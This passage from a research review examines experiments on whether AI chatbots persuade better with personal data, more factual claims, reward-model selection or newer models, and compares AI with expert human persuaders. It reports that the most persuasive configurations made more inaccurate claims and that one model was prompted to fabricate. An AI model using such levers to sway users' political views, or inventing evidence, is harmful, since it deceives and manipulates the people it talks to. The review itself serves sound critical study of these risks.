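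Only the levers study is large enough to support a claim of near equality. Its interval for the effect of personal data, from 0.22 to 0.64 points, excludes zero but is well within a margin of one point, so the effect was real but too small to matter by that margin. A party in a very close referendum might care about a quarter of a point, and by that stricter margin the same result would not support a claim of near equality.

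The effect of tailoring may also vary by issue, even if the average gain is small. In the video experiments, the advantage of targeting varied a lot between just two policies. The levers study covered 707 issues, and its average gain of 0.43 points could come from a tiny gain on all of them or a gain of several points on a few. The study had about 91,000 persuasive conversations, an average of about 130 per issue, which is far too few to measure a gain of a point or two on any one issue.

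## Experiments that favour tailoring, and how well they hold up

The most often cited result in favour of personalization comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 Americans held ten-minute written debates, some with each other and some with GPT-4.

### The debates with GPT-4

The computer assigned each pair one of 30 topics, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and assigned each participant a side to argue, regardless of their own view. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, wrote an opening argument, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and then rated their agreement again. Some human and AI opponents also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 had instructions to use these facts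 to make its arguments more convincing.

The researchers expressed how far people moved towards their opponent's side as odds, meaning the probability of ending above a given level of agreement with the opponent divided by the probability of ending at or below it. The baseline is a debate between two people who knew nothing about each other.

| Opponent | Odds compared with a human without personal data | 95% interval | P |
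|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

If the odds start out even, an 81.2% increase in the odds raises the probability from 50% to 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4%, which doesn't mean that 81% more people changed their minds. This calculation is the source of another widely quoted figure, that GPT-4 with personal data was the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time, excluding ties.

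The 81.2% also combines two changes, because it compares an AI that has personal data with a human who has none. Comparing the two GPT-4 conditions isolates the effect of tailoring. The ratio of their odds is 1.812 / 1.219, or about 1.49, so personal data raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%.

The original paper concluded that tailored GPT-4 strongly outperformed untailored GPT-4, but the P value of 0.04 it gave for this comparison came from a calculation error. In *Author Correction* (3 September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues put the gain at 48.7%, with a 95% interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a P value of 0.07. They now write that this comparison alone can't establish that personalization gives GPT-4 an extra advantage. They attribute this to the small groups, with only 150 debates in each GPT-4 condition.

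The correction raises the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07, which weakens the evidence only slightly. The evidence was already weak, and the estimated gain is still large. The corrected interval includes both no benefit and more than a doubling of the odds.

This odds ratio can be roughly converted to points for comparison with the levers study, where personal data added 0.43 points. A standard formula multiplies the ratio's natural logarithm by √3/π, so a ratio of 1.487 becomes 0.22 standard deviations. If, for illustration, the final opinions of people who started out alike have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 0 to 100 scale, the gain from tailoring is about 4 points, with an interval from about −0.3 to +9. The levers study's result falls inside that interval, so the two experiments are consistent.

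Salvi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 uses personal information better than people do. This information seemed to help GPT-4 and hinder humans, but neither effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. The human debaters also had only a few minutes to read a profile and think of a way to use it.

The format was also unusual because participants argued a side themselves. In every condition except tailored GPT-4, they tended to move towards the side they had argued. Salvi and colleagues point to earlier research in which people's opinions hardened as they expressed them. Participants' opponents therefore had to overcome the effect of that arguing, a problem that someone writing to a voter who is only reading does not have.

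### What GPT-4 had room to say

GPT-4's instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, or three to six in the whole debate, which left little room for facts and evidence. If a strong generic argument works mainly by supplying information, this limit would have made untailored GPT-4 less persuasive than usual, and a single point chosen for the listener might have mattered more. This could explain why tailoring looks more useful here than in longer conversations, but the experiment did not test this because it did not vary the length of GPT-4's turns.

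Salvi and colleagues found no differences between the tailored and untailored texts in features such as tone, analytical language or ease of reading. They suspect that the personal data changed which issues GPT-4 raised. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-4 used personal data to put much the same argument in different words. Salvi and colleagues hypothesize that choosing a different argument for each person may work where rewording doesn't, but they call the question very much open.

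Some researchers have since credited the whole 81.2% to personalization. For example, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) write in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* that personalization increases persuasiveness by over 80%, and they used the figure to set the sample size for their own experiment. In that experiment, GPT-4 wrote texts tailored to each reader's demographics and to a value the reader had described as important. The texts covered ten topics on which participants in the debates had changed their minds most.

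These tailored texts moved opinion no more than a neutral text did (a difference of −0.01 standard deviations). Dalmiere and colleagues report that they could not reproduce the 80% gain. But none of their participants read an untailored text by GPT-4, so their experiment could not measure a gain from tailoring. It does show that personal data don't guarantee a persuasive message.

### Messages matched to personality

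Salvi and colleagues tailored arguments to demographics. Other researchers expect tailoring to personality to work better, and their main evidence that language models can exploit personality is two papers from early 2024.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues report four studies with 1,788 people in total. Early versions of ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 wrote short advertisements and political appeals aimed at people with a particular trait. Participants judged the messages and filled in a personality questionnaire. Of the 33 effects the researchers tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

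The first study showed people pairs of iPhone advertisements, one written for people high in a trait and one for people low in it, and asked which was more effective. Among 120 participants, each standard deviation of extraversion went with a preference for the extravert's advertisement that was 0.40 standard deviations stronger, compared with 0.29 in a repeat with 471 people. The effect for openness to experience, a liking for new ideas and activities, fell from 0.36 to 0.16. Matching on agreeableness had no clear effect in either sample. Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements, or that it had aimed them at different personalities, made no detectable difference.

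These effects are on participants' ratings of how convincing a message was or whether it had made them more interested. The researchers did not compare opinions before and after. When each participant saw only one message per topic, a good match still raised the ratings, by 0.25 standard deviations for the iPhone and 0.23 for a speech about climate change. It had no clear effect on how much people said they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

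Most of these comparisons are between matched and mismatched messages, which can exaggerate the benefit of tailoring. Matz and colleagues acknowledge this and address it in their last study. They invited back 297 people whose personality they had already measured, and ChatGPT wrote each person a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers. Everyone also saw a generic advertisement for each product.

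For Rome, people who saw the tailored version first rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated the generic one, and would pay $117 more for the trip. The average gap between each person's own responses to the two versions was 0.24 points and $58. For the sneakers, the differences were smaller and could easily be due to chance.

The Rome result is the paper's best evidence for tailoring, though the generic advertisement may have been a weak comparison. The prompts asked only for a "short" text. In the paper's printed examples, the generic Rome advertisement has about 70 words and the three tailored ones have between 90 and 120. If the rest followed the same pattern, the tailored versions also had more space to describe the trip. The paper did not compare any of its political messages with a generic one, because the last study covered only a holiday and shoes.

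The researchers had planned to use each person's full personality profile, but dropped the idea because ChatGPT wrote separate sentences for openness, extraversion and conscientiousness instead of a single message for a person with all three traits. Those sentences leave little room for anything else in a short message.

The other paper is *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024). They asked people in the UK to rate ten political advertisements each, on a scale from 1 to 5, and measured each person's openness to experience. A separate model scored how well each advertisement should appeal to open people. The researchers then tested whether ratings fell as the gap between the person's score and the advertisement's score grew.

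| Advertisements | Participants | Change in rating for each extra unit of mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Real Facebook advertisements, first study | 440 | −0.07 |
| Real Facebook advertisements, repeat | about 800 | −0.08 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3 | about 800 | −0.01 (P = 0.057) |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | about 800 | −0.03 |

A unit here is one standard deviation. The match mattered less for the AI's versions than for the original advertisements. Everyone in the AI studies saw a version rewritten for either high or low openness, so these studies also lacked a generic text for comparison.

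Simchon and colleagues call the effects "rather small" and argue that they could still matter in an election. In their simulation, removing the typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 people. But "persuaded" here means rating the advertisement above the midpoint of the scale, which a person can do without changing their vote or their view of the issue. The researchers defend the measure with a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between rated persuasiveness and people's attitudes or intentions, which leaves about five-sixths of the variation unexplained.

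### The exchange with Teeny and Matz

The difference between ratings and opinions became part of a public disagreement in October 2024, when Teeny and Matz wrote a letter about Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, which had found no advantage for messages tailored to demographics. They objected to the choice of demographics over psychological traits. They also argued that GPT-4 had hardly personalized the messages, so the experiment did not fairly test whether personalization works.

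Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the point about weak tailoring and said their own data showed it. They said they had claimed only that tailoring with current models does not reliably make messages more persuasive, and that it may need richer data and more complex methods than many people had expected. They denied having concluded that personalization is ineffective. They also pointed out that their study had measured changes in attitude in a large randomized experiment, unlike several of the studies Teeny and Matz relied on, including the two personality papers.

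Both sides have a good point. An experiment with weak tailoring can't show what strong tailoring would do, and people may rate an advertisement highly without changing their opinions. The levers study later answered part of the letter by giving models people's own reasons for their views, but not their personality scores.

### Donations, advertisements and replies to abuse

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have moved beyond policy debates, with similarly mixed results. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested appeals for cancer charities by giving each participant a real bonus of 10 cents to keep or divide among six charities. Each charity had its own social media post of up to 280 characters, written by either GPT-4.5 or a person. The post was generic, tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to a false profile.

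In the first study, with 658 Americans, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts (P = 0.010). That result pools posts written by humans and by GPT-4.5. For GPT-4.5's posts alone, the P value was 0.059.

Caffier and colleagues suggest that tailoring worked better the second time because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. This can't explain the results for GPT-4.5, because the second study reused the model's posts from the first. Tailoring those posts produced no sign of a gain in one sample (P = 0.765) and a nearly significant gain in the other. The difference could be chance, or the new human posts on the same page may have changed how people divided their money.

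False tailoring did harm. The researchers reversed each reader's traits, so that an older, religious, right-leaning man saw a post meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. In the second study, readers rated GPT-4.5's falsely tailored posts 4.55 out of 7 for persuasiveness on average, compared with 4.94 for generic posts and 4.93 for accurately tailored ones. False tailoring also reduced donations in the first study, but in the second, falsely tailored posts raised almost exactly as much as generic ones. A campaign would seldom get every trait wrong, so its losses should be smaller. The researchers advise fundraisers who doubt their data to send generic appeals.

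*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) also tested personality matching, with 400 people and one-line advertisements that GPT-3.5 wrote for an invented phone. People high in openness rated the advertisement aimed at them 4.14 out of 5, while other people rated it 3.71. The advertisement for people high in neuroticism, who worry easily, scored 3.84 with its intended audience and 4.00 with everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance.

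These comparisons are between different people reading the same text. People high in openness may like new phones more, in which case they would also have rated a generic advertisement highly. To show a gain from tailoring, the researchers would have needed to give the same kind of person different messages, including a generic one.

The second study used general appeals, such as expert endorsement or popularity, instead of tailoring advertisements to personality. Of 800 people, 59.1% preferred the AI's advertisement to one made by humans. Because this study used newer models and added pictures, comparing it with the first study can't show whether general appeals work better than tailored ones. It also used only one pair of advertisements for each appeal.

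Counterspeech means replying to abusive comments to challenge them or calm the discussion. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) used a small Llama 2 model to reply to 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. The generic version received only the toxic comment. Other versions also received earlier messages in the thread, which makes a reply more responsive, or the commenter's past posts, which personalizes it.

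About 4,800 people rated the replies. Those who saw only the comment and the reply rated replies based on both the thread and the past posts as more likely than generic ones to persuade the commenter to be civil. Among people who also saw the background, only replies based on the thread alone had a clear advantage on that question. The best replies were also longer, averaging 59 to 74 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 56 for the generic ones.

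Four other context-aware versions did worse than the generic one, but probably not because of the personal data. The researchers had trained these versions further on other conversations, after which their replies averaged fewer than 20 tokens and often made no attempt to moderate. A version that had the same information but not the extra training did well.

As in the advertising studies, outsiders made these judgements by guessing how somebody else would react. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues that measured actual behaviour. In that experiment, replies tailored to the hateful post could backfire and increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

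### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways that their results are hard to compare directly. The last two rows of this table give the experiments on political opinion from the previous section.

| Study | Data used to tailor | Compared with | Message length | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Untailored GPT-4 | One or two sentences, three times | Change in agreement | Odds 48.7% higher, P = 0.07 |
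| Matz and colleagues, last study | One personality trait | Generic AI text | Short advertisement | Rating, stated willingness to pay | Gain for Rome, unclear for sneakers |
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Less well matched texts | Facebook advertisement | Rating | Very small gain |
| Caffier and colleagues | Four demographic facts | Generic posts | Up to 280 characters | Donations from a 10-cent bonus | Gain in one study of two |
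| Meguellati and colleagues | Openness or neuroticism | Readers without the trait | One line | Rating, stated intentions | Higher for openness only |
| Cima and colleagues | Thread and past comments | Reply to the comment alone | 59 to 74 tokens, against 56 | Rating by outsiders | Gain for some versions |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Voter attributes from a set of ten | Generic AI text | About 200 words | Opinion | 1.37 points lower, P = 0.226 |
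| Levers study | Opinion, reasons and demographics | Untailored conversation | Seven turns on average | Opinion | 0.43 points higher |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies use different baselines and outcomes. Only three of them compare tailored AI with untailored AI and measure changes in opinion: the debates, the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, and the levers study. Their estimates differ, but the two smaller studies have intervals wide enough to include the levers study's gain of about half a point. The more favourable results come mostly from studies that used ratings as the outcome or had no generic message for comparison.

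The type of data used for tailoring explains less of the variation in effect size than Teeny and Matz's argument implies. Salvi and colleagues estimated a large effect from tailoring to six demographic facts, while the levers study estimated a small one from tailoring to people's own reasons.

The subject of the message may matter more. One buyer can go to Rome for the nightlife and another for the museums, so a tailored advertisement can in effect offer each of them a different holiday. Matz and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their result was stronger for Rome than for sneakers. A carbon tax is the same policy for every reader. A persuader can stress different consequences to different people, but the strongest arguments may be the same for most of them.

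Message length fits the pattern only loosely. Several of the favourable results come from very short texts, which leave little room for facts, so a good fit with the reader might matter more. But the donation posts were also short, and tailoring them helped in only one of two studies. A study could test this idea by presenting the same tailored and generic arguments at several lengths.

Small samples also make the results harder to interpret, because a small experiment can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large. If final opinions again have a standard deviation of 20 points among people who started out alike, an experiment with 150 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a gain from tailoring only if the true gain is at least 6.5 points. Detecting a one-point gain with the same probability would take about 6,300 people in each group.

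## How the amount of information drives opinion change

Personal data made the AI only slightly more persuasive in the levers study. The researchers attribute much of the AI's persuasive effect to information, which they measure by counting the fact-checkable claims it makes in a conversation (information density).

### Counting the claims

A fact-checkable claim is a statement that someone could check against evidence, whether or not it is true. For example, "rail fares rose by 5% last year" counts, but "rail fares are a disgrace" does not. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 such claims from all 668,823 messages that the persuading models wrote, an average of 0.70 per message.

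Hackenburg and colleagues then hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 of these messages. The average of the two fact-checkers' counts correlated at 0.87 with GPT-4o's count (interval 0.84 to 0.90), where 1 would mean that one count perfectly predicts the other.

This is good agreement, but the test was easier than the real task. The researchers chose messages spread evenly between 0 and 10 claims, and a message with nine claims is easy to tell from one with none. Typical messages had far fewer claims, and their counts differed less. All the test messages also came from one model. If GPT-4o missed a third of the claims in every message, the correlation would stay the same, but the estimated effect of each claim would be too high.

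The count also gives a passing date as much weight as the figure that decides the argument.

### Eight ways to argue

The computer chose at random among eight prompts. The basic prompt instructed the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and the information prompt instructed it to present lots of high-quality facts and evidence. Three others instructed it to tell stories, to point out that similar or important people agree, or to use techniques from debates in the UK Parliament. The "moral reframing" prompt instructed it to link the policy to the listener's core moral values, and the "deep canvassing" prompt to draw out the listener's views before arguing. The last prompt described all of these strategies and let the model choose.

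The information prompt was the most persuasive. It moved opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. Averaged across the experiments, its advantage over the basic prompt was 2.29 points (interval 1.84 to 2.75), compared with 1.37 for the next-best prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

Moral reframing is a kind of tailoring, since the model has to work out what the listener values and argue from those values. Deep canvassing was designed for long conversations on voters' doorsteps. In a nine-minute chat, a model that began by asking questions had less time to argue. Both prompts may have failed because they left less room for facts, but the experiment can't rule out that the models used these techniques badly.

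### Choosing the best of twelve replies

The researchers' most successful training method was the reward model, which also worked without personal data. To build it, they collected 56,283 persuasive conversations with GPT-4o in which they had measured the person's opinion before and after. They then trained a copy of GPT-4o on these to predict from a partial conversation how persuasive it would turn out to be. At every turn of a new conversation, the reward model scored the persuader's drafts, and the system sent the one with the highest score.

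Selection doesn't change the persuading model, so it works even with commercial models whose inner workings are secret. It raised the persuasive effect of two Llama models that anyone can download by 2.32 points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the same models added only 0.26 points, which could be chance (P = 0.230).

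Commercial models gained less from selection, 0.63 points on average. The researchers expect that choosing among drafts written under different prompts would work better.

### The levers side by side

| Change | Gain in points | 95% interval or P |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
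| Reward-model selection, open models | 2.32 | P < 0.001 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | P < 0.001 |

Tailoring ranks last among these changes, but they differ greatly in cost. Anyone can tell a model to use facts, while training a model with ten times the computing power is extremely expensive. The figure for computing power is also the slope of a line fitted across 17 models. Among commercial models alone, the gain was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, perhaps because each company post-trains its models differently.

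The largest gain, 3.50 points, came from an update to GPT-4o, a commercial product. The researchers attribute it to post-training because the two versions are thought to be the same size. OpenAI's post-training methods aren't public. The newer version's effect of 11.76 points also exceeded those of GPT-4.5 (10.51) and Grok-3 (9.05), which are probably much larger models. A company can therefore make its chatbot considerably more persuasive in a routine update, and users would have no easy way to notice.

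To estimate the largest effect these factors could have together, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points and contained an average of 22.1 claims, compared with 5.6 in a typical conversation.

### What each claim is worth

For each round of conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the average number of claims and the average final opinion under each of the eight prompts, then fitted a line through these averages. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change (interval 0.23 to 0.38).

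The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Unlike the slope, which measures how steep the line is, the correlation measures how closely the prompts follow it. With eight prompts in each of four rounds, the data can't determine the correlation well and are compatible with anything from almost no relationship to an almost perfect one.

The researchers also estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between experimental conditions, such as a small model telling stories and a large one listing facts. Among commercial models alone, the estimate is 75%. They predicted the number of claims in each condition, then compared how well that prediction explained opinion change with the best prediction they could make from the conditions themselves. The percentages are shares of what the conditions could predict,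 and don't measure how much facts contributed to any one person's change of mind.

All of these estimates share a weakness because the researchers randomly assigned prompts, not claims. A model told to use evidence may also write longer messages, organize them better or sound more expert, so the slope may include the effects of these changes as well as the effect of the claims.

The reward-model results suggest that something besides the number of claims matters. Selecting replies with the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models' arguments. At 0.30 points each, those claims should have added about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32. The researchers cite this result in support of information density because claims and persuasion both rose, but the extra claims explain only about 15% of the gain. The reward model may have been choosing better claims, or replies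 that suited the listener better.

The number of claims explains much more of the difference for the most persuasive conversations. The top 500 had 16.5 more claims than average, which corresponds to about 5 points on the same slope, and their effect was 6.5 points above average. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the other prompts.

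Newer models may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message in 1,500 conversations on 60 of the same issues, almost three times the figure in the levers study. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, but the comparison is rough because the levers study's average covers 19 models, some of them very small, and eight different prompts.

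### AI against debaters and canvassers

If facts persuade and a model can produce them almost instantly, AI should be more persuasive than even very skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested this in three experiments on ten UK policies. Participants were assigned either an AI or a human persuader for a text conversation and were not told which. Every AI persuader had the information prompt. A control group instead chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

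The researchers designed the contest to give the human persuaders a good chance of winning. They ran a tournament with 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations. The top four persuaders in each group won prizes of up to £1,000.

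| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by about 1.0 point, which could be chance (interval −0.5 to 2.5).

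AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. The researchers also divided the listeners into 49 overlapping groups by age, politics, personality and similar traits, and AI had a clear lead in 45 of them. This is some evidence that whatever makes AI persuasive works on most kinds of people. AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, versus 5.4 among the better informed), which is what we would expect if people were learning from the AI.

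### An AI held to human speed

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI sent 294 words in less than a second. For the second experiment, the researchers made a version of the AI that had to write messages of about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one.

Models follow length limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target length every day to bring the overall average to 51 words. For example, if messages had averaged 60 words in the first half of the experiment, the target for the second half would be 42. The final average was 55.

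The constraint removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained one (interval 2.8 to 5.5), and the average number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

This is the strongest causal evidence that the volume of what an AI writes matters, because the computer assigned the constraint at random. But it doesn't isolate the effect of information, because the constraint made messages shorter and slower as well as less factual. A short message has less room to explain a point or answer an objection, and a wait of a minute and a half may make people lose interest. The constrained AI also seemed 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale, which could have made it more or less convincing.

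Listeners' ratings give some support to the idea that the amount of information drives opinion change. The constraint lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 11.8 points each. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. However, people who are less persuaded for any reason will probably rate the arguments lower.

A cleaner experiment would change one thing at a time. One group could get the full 294 words after a 92-second wait, another short messages instantly, and a third long messages with few factual claims.

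The experiment's rules also complicate the comparison with humans, who couldn't copy and paste and had to wait for the other person's reply before they started typing. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could deliver facts much faster than these debaters did.

The researchers also found that the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The relationship is logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims adds about the same amount of persuasion. Going from 5 claims to 10, for example, adds about as much as going from 20 to 40. No clear difference remained between humans and AI once the analysis accounted for the number of claims.

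But the number of claims alone doesn't explain why the constrained AI and the coached debaters tied. After coaching, the debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of only about 4.6, while the constrained AI made 12. If the number of claims alone explained the 4.2 points the AI lost under the constraint, each doubling of claims would add about 2.6 points, and the constrained AI should have beaten the debaters by about 3.6 points. But the upper end of the interval for the actual difference is only 1.6. The debaters apparently changed opinions more per claim, perhaps because they picked better claims.

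### Taking the facts away

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether facts matter. They studied conversations with AI models about candidates in national elections in three countries and about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. They found that the models relied more on relevant facts and evidence than on sophisticated psychological techniques. When the researchers stopped the models from using facts and evidence, their persuasive effect fell by more than half, according to PsyPost.

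In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed that talking with an AI could durably reduce people's belief in a conspiracy theory. The conversations were personal in the sense that the model responded to the particular theory each person believed. *Just the facts* followed up with 1,297 people in eight groups, varying key features of the GPT-4 conversation between groups. Belief still fell with most of these changes, so the effect doesn't depend on one exact set-up.

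Banning a model from using facts may make a conversation worse in ways that have nothing to do with facts, just as an information prompt may improve it in such ways. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) raise this objection to the experiment by Lin and colleagues. A model that has to avoid every fact may become vague or evasive, and people may dislike that more than they miss the facts. The large drop in persuasion shows that models need facts to argue normally, but it doesn't show how much more persuasive a normal argument becomes when it contains more of them.

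### A prompt that doesn't help every model

Chen and colleagues also tested the information prompt itself, using the exact wording from the levers study. They ran two experiments, in August and November 2025, with a total of 19,145 Americans. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status. The main outcome was the percentage of people who ended up on the AI's side, so the results can't be compared directly with the average shifts in the levers study.

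Overall, the information prompt did no better than a plain instruction to persuade. On immigration in the first experiment, for example, it raised support by 19.6 points and the plain prompt raised it by 21.0. The results varied widely between models.

| Model | Plain prompt, points | Information prompt, points | Difference on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.09 |
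| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +0.12 |
| Grok 4, August | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | +0.06 |
| Grok 4, November | 10.4 | 13.7 | +0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −0.24 |

The last column uses people's full answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", instead of counting only which side they ended on. By this measure, the information prompt did better with every model except OpenAI's. Several of these differences could be due to chance, but the pattern is closer to that of the levers study than the headline result suggests. With OpenAI's GPT-5, the information prompt reduced the share of people persuaded on both topics, whichever side the model argued.

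A possible explanation comes from another model, GPT-5.2, which rated 4,790 of the conversations for ten features on a scale from 1 to 5. With the information prompt, GPT-5's rating for using named sources and numbers rose from 1.8 to 4.8. But its rating for asking questions about the person fell from 4.0 to 2.8, and its rating for hedging rose from 3.1 to 3.6. Claude's rating for sources rose almost as much, while its rating for questions fell only from 3.8 to 3.5. The prompt therefore changed more than the amount of information GPT-5 gave, and the loss may have come from those other changes.

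Conversations with more named sources and numbers did not change minds more. For each step up the rating scale, opinion shifted by 0.007 points on the five-point scale, with an interval from −0.013 to 0.026. The levers study measured something different, which may explain why its result seems to contradict this one. Chen and colleagues did not count claims, and a message can make many factual claims without naming a source. GPT-5 also wrote more than any other model, a median of 1,096 words per conversation, so it may already have been making many claims before anyone told it to.

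Other features were much more strongly linked to opinion change, but the researchers warn against treating these links as causal. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person phone their representative, were associated with large shifts towards the AI's position, and rebuttals with smaller ones. A model may suggest a phone call because the person already agrees, and rebut someone because they are resisting.

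### Length, effort or the right reason

Facts make messages longer, so length might explain why messages with more facts are more persuasive. But when the expert-humans study included the number of claims and the number of words in the same analysis, claims had the stronger link to persuasion. This was despite computers counting words exactly but making mistakes with claims, which should have given words an advantage. Chen and colleagues' experiments also provide evidence against the length explanation, since GPT-5 wrote about 40% more words than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but was less persuasive overall.

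People may also treat a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. A fast stream of long messages may also give them no time to think of objections. Research on attitudes suggests that opinions formed with little thought fade sooner, but in a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had not faded proportionally more than the human persuaders' effect. The weak link between named sources and persuasion also counts against the idea that people respond mainly to the appearance of evidence. A direct test would add true but irrelevant claims to the argument. If these worked as well as relevant ones, people would be responding to the appearance of evidence.

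The other possibility is that each listener has a few particular doubts, and a persuader who makes 30 claims is more likely to answer them than one who makes five. The expert-humans study lists this explanation, but its data can't separate it from the others. If it is correct, information density can substitute for tailoring. A model that doesn't know which argument will work on someone can present all of them and let the listener select. It would need far fewer words if it could predict the right one.

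This explanation fits the result for the coached debaters, who did as well as the constrained AI while making fewer than half as many claims. It fits the other evidence less well. In the levers study, a static 200-word message from GPT-4o had more than two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, although it couldn't reply to anyone's doubts. Telling models people's reasons in advance also produced only a small gain, but this is weaker evidence against the explanation because models that weren't told could ask.

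## Whether the evidence has to be true

A count of fact-checkable claims includes both true and false ones, and a listener in a nine-minute conversation may be unable to tell them apart. "Rail fares rose by 5% last year" looks the same whether the model took the figure from official statistics or made it up. The listener sees apparent evidence, meaning claims that look like evidence whether or not they are accurate.

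Honest persuaders have an advantage if people respond to accuracy, because more real evidence supports their case. If people respond only to whether a claim appears to be supported, a liar can do just as well, and perhaps better, by inventing the ideal statistic.

### Accuracy in the levers study

In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate every claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 and counted anything above 50 as accurate. On a test set of 198 messages, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate.

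But accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in the next. In the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, which moved opinion by 15.9 points, 30.0% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%. These figures come from the final version of the paper. The earlier draft put the inaccurate share in those conversations at 29.7%.

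Newer models were not reliably more accurate. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier.

| Change | Persuasion, points | Share of claims that were accurate, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Reward-model selection, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
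| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (P = 0.230) | +4.89 |
| Telling a Llama model to fabricate | −0.73 (P = 0.157) | −2.51 |

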